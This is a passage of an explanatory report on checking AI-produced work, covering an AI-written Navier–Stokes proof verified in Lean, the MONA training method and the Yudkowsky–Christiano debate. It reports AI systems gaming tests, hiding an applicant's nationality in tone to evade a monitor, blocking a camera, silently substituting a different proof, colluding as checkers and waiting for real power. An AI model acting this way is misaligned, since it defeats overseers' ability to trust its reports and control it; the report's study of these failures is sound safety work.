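OpenAI published the proof itself rather than through a journal, which doesn't start the two-year wait. Even if a journal had published it the same day, the institute couldn't have awarded the prize before September 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, but that may matter less than it seems, because the institute accepts neither direct submissions nor requests to recognise a solution. Someone still has to get the proof into a suitable journal, where referees would have to work through the writing that specialists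 found so hard to follow.

On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". In December, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules for the Riemann prize, which also govern the Navier-Stokes prize, come from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

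A two-year wait makes sense when careful readers are the main protection against mistakes. The rules don't mention proof assistants, and after the Lean check, two more years of reading may add little evidence that the theorem is true. If people read the paper, the wait is more useful for finding out whether the written argument is sound and whether anyone can build on its ideas.

### A wrong proof that became a right one

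Bastounis and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, looked at whether the Lean version supports the written proof. They start with a much easier theorem, which is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which rewrites p(x) as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and claims that both factors are at least zero for these values of x. Both steps fail at x = 0. There p(x) is 1 but the product is −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. The correct factorisation is

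p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

which does prove the theorem, since a square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1.

They gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Someone who saw only that the translation compiled might conclude that the original argument was right.

Such swaps are likely because people have the AI write a formal proof, run it through Lean, and revise it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the result proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it follows the original reasoning. If the original is wrong, a faithful translation will never pass, so the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof. That proof still helps show that the theorem is true, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the original proof works.

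### Four derivatives or five

The same team found a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's proof. Lemma 8.6 concerns a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and an operation called N that measures how fast a function changes along a fixed slanted line. The lemma reverses N and limits how rough the result can be. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper states that

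‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

while the closest results in Lean establish only

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K may depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper needs four extra derivatives of F and the Lean version needs five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, because it assumes more about F to reach the same kind of conclusion.

Writing F as a sum of waves explains the difference. The paper's assumption means that a wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by about kᵐ, and reversing N can multiply it by about k again, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute about k × 1/k³, or 1/k², and the total over all frequencies is finite. With only three extra derivatives, they would contribute about 1/k, and the total would be infinite.

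The Lean proof instead reuses a general result that needs an extra derivative. The extra derivative makes the sum converge faster than necessary, and reusing the result was probably just a convenient shortcut. If the paper is right about the loss from reversing N, the calculation above shows that its stronger bound holds too. The mismatch therefore looks harmless, but a person had to do that calculation because Lean had checked a different bound.

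Another mismatch is harder to assess. It occurs in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version also uses how steeply that difference varies, and it derives its bound differently. Neither bound follows easily from the other.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, also thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That would explain the mismatches, but it would also mean that the written proof has no complete formal check.

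The cubic is enough to establish the claim in the study's subtitle that Lean verification "does not guarantee" a correct written proof. The Lean version is still some evidence for OpenAI's paper, because Lean has checked any steps the two share. Two examples can't show how much of the paper those steps cover, and finding out would take the slow comparison that the translation was supposed to make unnecessary.

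Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether the objects it describes exist and therefore whether a faithful translation is possible. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't prevent people from comparing one paper with one file.

### Where AI help needed no trust, and where it did

GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean proof, but people didn't have to trust the model to believe the theorem, because Lean checked every step. This is about the best case for the assisted standard, since the AI does nearly all the work and people only have to check a short statement and rely on well-tested software.

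No software can confirm that the paper and the code make the same argument. Bastounis and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to compare the two. They told it that they were concerned about Lemma 8.6, and after 3 minutes and 24 seconds it pointed out the difference between four and five derivatives, citing the page and the lines of code so that they could check both themselves. But they had told the AI where to look and what to look for, so this doesn't show that it would have found the mismatch by itself.

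A project by Meta shows the risk of having AI also judge the translation. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean code. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious problems. Meta had claimed success on 56% of the target statements in one book, but a user who examined those statements could not find one without a fatal error. The code had compiled, so these were errors that Lean doesn't catch.

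### Three questions about one proof

People who ask whether the Navier–Stokes proof is correct may mean any of three questions.

| Question | Who can judge | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the intended one? | People who know both Lean and fluid equations | Hansen thinks it matches; the official problem allows a force, but many experts leave it out |
| Is the theorem true? | Lean, once people have confirmed the statement | The code compiles |
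| Is the written argument sound? | Specialists who work through the paper | Unsettled; at least two steps differ from the Lean version |

The statement needs the most careful human attention, because a mistake in it would also undermine the answer about the theorem. It is also short enough for a panel to examine thoroughly. The Yang–Mills committee examined OpenAI's original formal theorem this way and found it too weak.

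Which answer matters depends on how someone uses the paper. Someone who uses the theorem in another proof needs it to be true and can ignore the 166 pages. Someone who borrows the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 needs that bound to be right, and the Lean code covers only the weaker bound. A student hoping to learn how blow-ups happen needs the written argument to be sound and readable.

### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

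Mathematicians faced a similar problem with the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density grocers get by stacking oranges in a pyramid. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with contributions from his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and relied on about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

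The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify every computer calculation. The calculations were too long to check by hand, even for experts with plenty of time. The journal published the proof in 2005.

Hales had already begun a project to produce a formal proof using two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. It took from 2003 to 2014, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. Hales first rewrote the argument in detail, changing parts of the geometry, and people then formalised the new version using his text as a plan. An advantage of this slower method is that readers have a human explanation that should follow the formal proof fairly closely. The formal proof doesn't follow the argument that the referees had examined, and Hales and his collaborators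 published a list of errors in that earlier argument.

Someone could do the same for Navier–Stokes by writing a new explanation based on the Lean code. If an AI translated the code back into English, someone would still have to check that the translation matched the code, as Bastounis and colleagues point out.

### Is a proof that nobody can survey a proof?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer checked well over a thousand cases. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, whether this was a proof in the usual sense. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read one through and see that it worked. Nobody could check so many cases by hand, so believing the four-colour proof depended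 partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly, much as a physicist depends on an instrument. Tymoczko didn't want mathematicians to reject the theorem, but he thought accepting it changed what they meant by a proof.

Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon, who publishes ordinary proofs at first. Later Simon reports that some proofs are too long to print but that he has verified them himself. The other Martians trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a form of argument. He thought that relying on a computer had the same form, except that people had better evidence that computers were reliable than the Martians had about Simon.

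The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to check a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. If he is right, Lean is another way to check proofs, and a better one for very long proofs. His view also suits an overseer deciding whether to accept AI work, who needs to know how often a checking method misses errors, whether or not mathematicians call the result a proof.

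A reader who can't follow a step in OpenAI's written paper has to take the AI's word for it, whereas someone running the Lean code doesn't have to trust OpenAI or its models. But reading a proof used to show mathematicians both that a theorem was true and why. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, who wrote about the Riemann proof in November that proof and understanding "are now clearly two quite different things". Lean can check a proof without explaining it, so mathematicians who already believe the Navier–Stokes theorem have kept trying to read the paper.

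## Whether human-evaluable work is enough

Mathematicians can accept the Navier–Stokes theorem without understanding its proof because the proof checker Lean has checked every step. No comparable checker exists for most of the work people want from advanced AI, such as medicines, research plans and business decisions. People who accept only what they can evaluate will reject some sound work, possibly including the work they most need.

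Whether human-evaluable work is enough depends on what the work is for. An AI that designed only medicines people could test would still be very useful. Developers who intend to keep building more capable systems need more than that. Carlsmith suggests in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* that moving safely from one generation of very capable AI to the next probably requires the first generation's help. Others want something even more powerful, enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

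### Rewarding a step before anyone sees the result

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, limits what an AI can learn by rewarding each step that an overseer expects to be useful, whatever happens afterwards. It is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval because the AI is trained to optimize one step at a time, while the overseer considers later consequences. Its aim is similar to that of Christiano's approval-directed agents.

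The method targets reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps. For example, an AI might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught. Neither step earns much alone, so an overseer who looks at them separately may not see why the AI disabled the sensor.

Suppose an AI in situation s takes action a, gets an immediate reward r(s, a), and gets rewards r₁, r₂ and so on at later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

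r(s, a) + expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action improves future prospects.

Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and γ is 1. Easy tests earn 0.8 from the overseer and lead to an expected 1.0 for the program, since almost any program passes them. Thorough tests earn 0.9 and lead to an expected 0.6. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because it adds the two rewards, giving 1.8 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones. MONA counts only the overseer's score for the tests, so it favours the thorough ones. For this to work, the overseer has to rate the easy tests at least slightly lower, but doesn't have to notice that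 they set up a hack.

Farquhar and colleagues ran almost this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to show much. Another copy of the model rated the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, then programs that passed those tests without solving the problem. It scored higher on its own tests than the model trained with MONA, but lower on good tests the researchers had held back.

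In a second experiment, the AI had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched nationality every time but cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained AI scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise.

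The AI had hidden the information in its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent, it wrote that her debts were very low for her income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it stressed how little she had left over. Swapping the nationality labels sharply reduced the ordinarily trained AI's performance but not that of the AI trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

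In the third experiment, the AI had to push one box into a hole on a small grid, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. An AI that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but an AI trained with MONA didn't. Adding errors to the overseer's estimates made the MONA-trained AI less reliable at the task, although letting it plan a few steps ahead could make up for this without leading it to block the camera.

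The researchers designed these simple environments to contain a hack, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The experiments still show that the same rewards can produce a hack under ordinary training and none under MONA. A monitor isn't an adequate substitute, since the one in the loan experiment read everything the AI wrote and still didn't prevent the hack. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

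### How good can such an AI be?

An AI limited to steps its overseer likes can still outperform the overseer. Suppose the overseer can estimate how well a human expert would do by taking over after each possible step. MONA then trains the AI to take the step after which the expert would do best. The expert's own choice is among the options, so the AI's step is at least as good, and the same is true at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates and training, the AI always earns at least as much reward as the expert.

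The MONA paper suggests, however, that AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, because top players at first thought it was a mistake. An AI that learns only from its overseer's foresight gives up moves whose effects the overseer can't foresee, whether they are brilliant or harmful.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this a good trade only in some circumstances, depending on how much harm or good a strategy nobody understands could do, and how likely the AI is to learn a harmful or a beneficial one. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could usually spot and fix their hacks. They wanted the method ready for when that changed.

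MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering its user in a single answer. The researchers therefore advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, which may be very small for a very capable AI.

### Who gives the approval

Much of the debate about MONA concerns the overseer's estimate. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA had avoided easy tests, since they were correct and should have earned full marks. Lindner replied that the rating model seemed to score thorough tests higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks a human rater would usually also sense that something looked odd. If the overseer rated both kinds of test equally, the rewards would not favour the thorough ones.

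Filan also raised an objection, which he credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that an overseer who judges a step by imagining where it leads can imagine wrongly. An AI might write the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer might approve it because the book will obviously sell, without realising that the book is turning into propaganda for AI. The AI would then learn to pursue a long-term plan that the overseer would have rejected on a closer look.

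Better forecasters might help, and Farquhar and colleagues discuss several. In the safest version, the overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so the researchers expect that the overseer should often predict how useful the step will be if the AI carries on instead. The overseer could also hire a research team or open a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But if the loan experiment used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why, and the overseer would then reward the hack based on their forecast.

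Letting the overseer see the real outcome is the least safe choice, and at the extreme it makes MONA the same as ordinary training. The researchers tested a milder version in which a fixed copy of the AI finished each loan decision and the result determined the approval. The AI learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the ideal overseer in the box-pushing game with simple models trained to predict good behaviour and hacking.

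| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' data. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, while the original had about a million. As Heath notes, an AI that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the zero in that row may reflect incompetence. A longer run could bring back either the ability or the hacking.

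MONA's basic version assumes something like the individual standard, with one overseer forecasting from what they already know, although language models served as the overseer in the experiments. A panel could recognise more good plans than one overseer, and AI advisers could recognise still more if people had reason to trust them. Training can use approvals that took weeks to produce, so time is less of a problem than it sounds. The institutional standard fits badly because an institution's greatest advantage over a panel is that it sees how the work turns out, and MONA works by keeping that information out of the reward. An institution can still contribute what it learned from earlier cases.

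### Research as good as the best experts'

Carlsmith thinks AI may not need to be far more capable than people for its work to be enough. If AI systems could safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts, they could do it faster and in much larger amounts, and help work out how to align their successors. Experts can already recognise good research by other experts, so limiting AI to work that experts can evaluate needn't exclude research of this quality.

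This argument assumes the panel standard, with a scientific field to correct the panel's mistakes. It is strongest for research with a measurable result. Suppose an AI claims to have cut the number of lies a model tells on a 500-question test from 40 to 10. Experts can write 500 new questions and see whether the improvement holds, even if they would never have thought of the method. But the new questions won't settle the conceptual question of whether the test captures the sort of lying that would matter in a powerful AI.

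The evidence on whether experts can recognise good research is mixed. The authors who rejected work by Kirgis and colleagues' AI agents apparently had no trouble deciding, but the NeurIPS committees, which also had to judge importance, often disagreed. A field faces the same difficulty when it must choose which of a thousand AI-written ideas to pursue.

Two differences between AI and human experts weaken the argument. Experts usually assume that a colleague is honest, but they may not be justified in assuming this of an AI. The benefit Carlsmith hopes for also depends largely on AI producing much more research, and a small field might leave most of it unread.

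"Enough to go on from" also means repeating the same kind of judgment for each new generation of AI. If people have a 5% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system each time, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations is about 40%. If each generation helps them halve the chance of error for the next, the chance of any mistake stays below 10% however many generations there are. Carlsmith's argument therefore depends on AI help improving evaluation at least as fast as new systems make it harder.

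Under the individual standard, the argument covers only the research that one overseer knows well. The institutional standard supports the argument best, since a field can replicate results and discard the bad ones, but there may not be time for that if new AI systems arrive in quick succession. AI assistance could save time, but the experiments so far provide little evidence about whether it works for judging a research programme.

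### Is anything checkable also powerful enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks any ceiling of this kind would be too low. His essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as people's. He believes that once one group can build an AGI that could kill everyone, others will be able to within a couple of years, so someone has to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act" that stops the others from building theirs. His example is destroying all the world's advanced computer chips, which he offers as a rough measure of the power required, not as a recommendation.

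"There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable," he writes. He argues that people can't perform a pivotal act now, or they wouldn't need AGI to do it. An AGI that could plan one would have to know things about the world that people don't, so people couldn't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. He adds that if people could fully foresee the effects of an AI's plans in some area, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that area.

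The weak point in this argument is the inference that people can't check what they don't know. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check the answer. Yudkowsky replies that some things remain baffling even after an explanation. If you showed people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner, they couldn't tell from it why cold air would come out, because the design relies on physics they hadn't discovered.

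Christiano calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He says that in practical research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He also rejects the idea that one act has to be pivotal, because safe AI systems could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risks of unsafe systems. People could train AI on small tasks that give quick results and combine those abilities in large projects, initially with many humans taking part.

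If Christiano is right about this, people may be able to approve thousands of smaller pieces of work instead of one plan for saving the world. There could still be errors in how the pieces fit together, but each piece would be far less likely to depend on knowledge that its checkers lack.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also have different kinds of checking in mind. Yudkowsky describes people inspecting a plan before anyone carries it out, as an individual or a panel would. The experience Christiano appeals to usually includes trying things. An engineer can run programs on a new computer chip without following every detail of its design, and people in the thirteenth century could have switched the air conditioner on. So Yudkowsky's claim is false under the institutional standard for anything people can safely try first.

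He accepts a good deal of this. He thinks ordinary human science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he objects that people will have neither, because the first serious mistake with a dangerous AI could leave nobody alive to learn from it. Christiano agrees that there may be a first critical try, but he expects people to learn a great deal from earlier experiments and failures. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He concedes that some of the highest-level questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, since developers can build valuable products without solving alignment.

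Yudkowsky also doubts that AI assistance can make up for the knowledge people lack, because a very capable AI asked to check another's design might collude with it. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, while its checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to give the checker half the universe if it approves the design, and only the checker is intelligent enough to verify the commitment. This is a reason to distrust AI checkers of that ability, but it gives little reason to distrust weaker checkers that people can test, or software such as Lean.

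Yudkowsky's essay also considers a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months. They could presumably follow such a book, but an AI could write one that looked just as convincing, and its readers wouldn't know whether anyone had tried its methods. The future textbook is trustworthy because of the century of testing behind it, which is process-focused evidence.

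In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that if he came to believe, as Christiano does, that checking solutions is generally easy, most of his other views about AI would shift to match Christiano's.

### Actions that work for reasons nobody can find

A ceiling can also exclude useful work that isn't especially powerful, a problem Christiano raised for his own approach. Some actions may reliably have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he finds it plausible that a good deal of intelligent human behaviour depends on such regularities. If an overseer approves only actions they understand, their AI will never take such actions, but a competitor's less restricted AI will.

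His example is an AI that protects computers from attack. Suppose the AI recommends an obscure change to the network settings and can't explain it in terms the overseer understands. The overseer tries the change, and the security system records no intrusions for a month. The change may have stopped the attacks, or it may have stopped the system from recording them. A month without recorded intrusions is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for either explanation.

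Christiano considers several responses. The overseer could refuse any change they can't understand, with the drawback just described. They could get more help from AI until they understand the change, but by then a more capable AI might be proposing changes that are even harder to understand. Or they could accept the change because it worked, but then an AI that knows how to fool the security system can take advantage of them. Christiano prefers to make sure that the overseer knows everything relevant that the AI knows. One way to try this is to train an AI adviser on the same data as the AI that proposes the changes, so that whatever one learns is available to the other. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that the adviser will use everything it learns.

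A better test would often help. The company could hire outsiders to attack the network and keep their own record of whether they got in. If the settings hid intrusions instead of preventing them, the outsiders would get in and know it. This test works even if nobody understands the settings, as long as the AI can't influence the outsiders' record. So the objection is strong against an individual or a panel that only inspects proposals, but much weaker against an institution that can design independent tests.

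### Understanding is a stricter demand

A comprehension ceiling would allow only work that people can evaluate and whose workings they also understand. This makes it stricter than an evaluability ceiling, which could allow the network settings when a comprehension ceiling would not. Good tests can separate sound from unsound work even when nobody can explain it, as with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. An objection to one ceiling therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

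MONA is closer to a comprehension ceiling. Lindner told Filan that it rewards only plans that people understand. In practice this distinction can be unclear, since an overseer might approve a step only because similar steps have worked before. Christiano warns that this kind of reasoning is hard to do without and reintroduces some of the danger. An AI could have made the earlier steps merely look successful.

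Understanding how something works doesn't guarantee that people will foresee its harms either. Freon, introduced around 1930, replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators and later cooled many buildings. Engineers understood how it cooled the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases of this kind could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A comprehension ceiling would have allowed Freon, because its harm depended on chemistry high in the atmosphere, unrelated to how an air conditioner works.

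It would also have passed decades of use in people's homes. Outcome tests catch harms that someone measures, and understanding helps people decide what to measure. A comprehension ceiling is most useful when a work's creator might be hiding something in a part that no one has explained. For ordinary drugs in well-run trials, the same rule would mostly keep useful treatments from patients.

### A safety argument due in six months

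Suppose a company has trained a new AI system and wants it to take over most of the company's own AI research, with wide access to its computers. The board has six months to decide. An earlier AI has written a 200-page argument that this would be safe, based on four claims:

- The system can't break out of the company's network.
- It follows instructions in tests.
- The company's monitors would catch it if it tried to sabotage the research.
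- It will behave as well with real power as it did in the tests.

One board member could read the argument in about 33 hours at ten minutes a page. They could notice contradictions and ask whether the conclusion follows from the four claims. They would have trouble telling whether the tests were good, and they could not repeat them alone.

A panel of eight specialists with two months could do much better on the first three claims. They could try to break out of the network, write new tests, and plant acts of sabotage to check the monitors. But even if the monitors missed only 1% of such acts, a system that tried 20 times would have about an 18% chance of at least one going undetected.

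Part of the institutional standard would also be available. Outside laboratories could repeat the tests within six months, since experiments on AI run quickly, and regulators could compare the argument with earlier ones that had turned out to be wrong. But the board couldn't wait for the argument to go through years of criticism and use. That can be a serious loss even for a much simpler argument. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody pointed out the mistake until Percy Heawood did eleven years later.

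AI assistants could search far more of the system's records than the panel could read, and could attack the network continuously. As with any critic, a confirmed flaw would justify rejecting the argument. If the assistants found nothing, that would be little evidence that the argument is sound unless the board knew how often they miss real flaws. They might also face an obfuscated argument, one containing an error they couldn't locate.

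The fourth claim is the hardest under every standard because all the evidence comes from situations in which the system had no real power. A trustworthy system and one that was waiting for its chance could behave identically in them, so no judge could tell the two apart by their behavior. Tools that examine a system's inner workings might reveal a difference, but people would first have to show that the tools work on systems that are trying to hide something. Nobody could give the board a measured false-acceptance rate for this claim by the deadline.

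The board could ask for a narrower permission, such as letting the system write code in an isolated copy of the company's network, with people approving each change before it went any further. Most mistakes there would be visible and reversible, so outcomes could count as evidence. After six months the company would have a record of how the system does that kind of work, though the record wouldn't establish what the system would do with full access. The idea is much the same as MONA's small steps and Christiano's many modest contributions.

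Whether the smaller permission is enough depends on the company's situation. If the isolated system can do most of the useful research, the board loses little by waiting. But if a less careful rival will give its own system full access in the meantime, Yudkowsky would say that the world is no safer, even though the board has made one AI safe. Christiano would probably reply that six months of checked research could help everyone, including the rival.

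### The claims under each standard

The table below gives this report's own verdicts on the four claims. The people who made the claims may well disagree.

| Claim | Standard it assumes | Individual | Panel | Institutional | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding only steps that look good in advance can produce safe and capable AI (Farquhar and colleagues) | Mostly individual | Removes the reward for many multi-step hacks, but limits the AI to what one person can foresee | Allows more good plans | Past results help; using the outcomes of the AI's own steps brings hacks back | Allows more good plans if people can trust the advisers |
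| Alignment research at top-expert level is enough to go on from (Carlsmith) | Panel | Holds only in the overseer's own field | Plausible for measurable and experimental work, doubtful for conceptual work | Best supported, but may be too slow | Could save time; untested on whole research programmes |
| Nothing checkable is powerful enough to prevent catastrophe (Yudkowsky) | Individual or panel, before any trial | Plausible for a single large plan | Plausible for a single large plan, weaker for many small contributions | Fails where people can safely try things first; plausible where the first failure is fatal | Unsettled; depends on whether the checkers are honest and capable |
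| A ceiling excludes useful actions that nobody can explain (Christiano) | Individual or panel, by inspection | Holds | Holds | Mostly fails where independent tests exist | Depends on whether advisers can learn and share what the AI knows |
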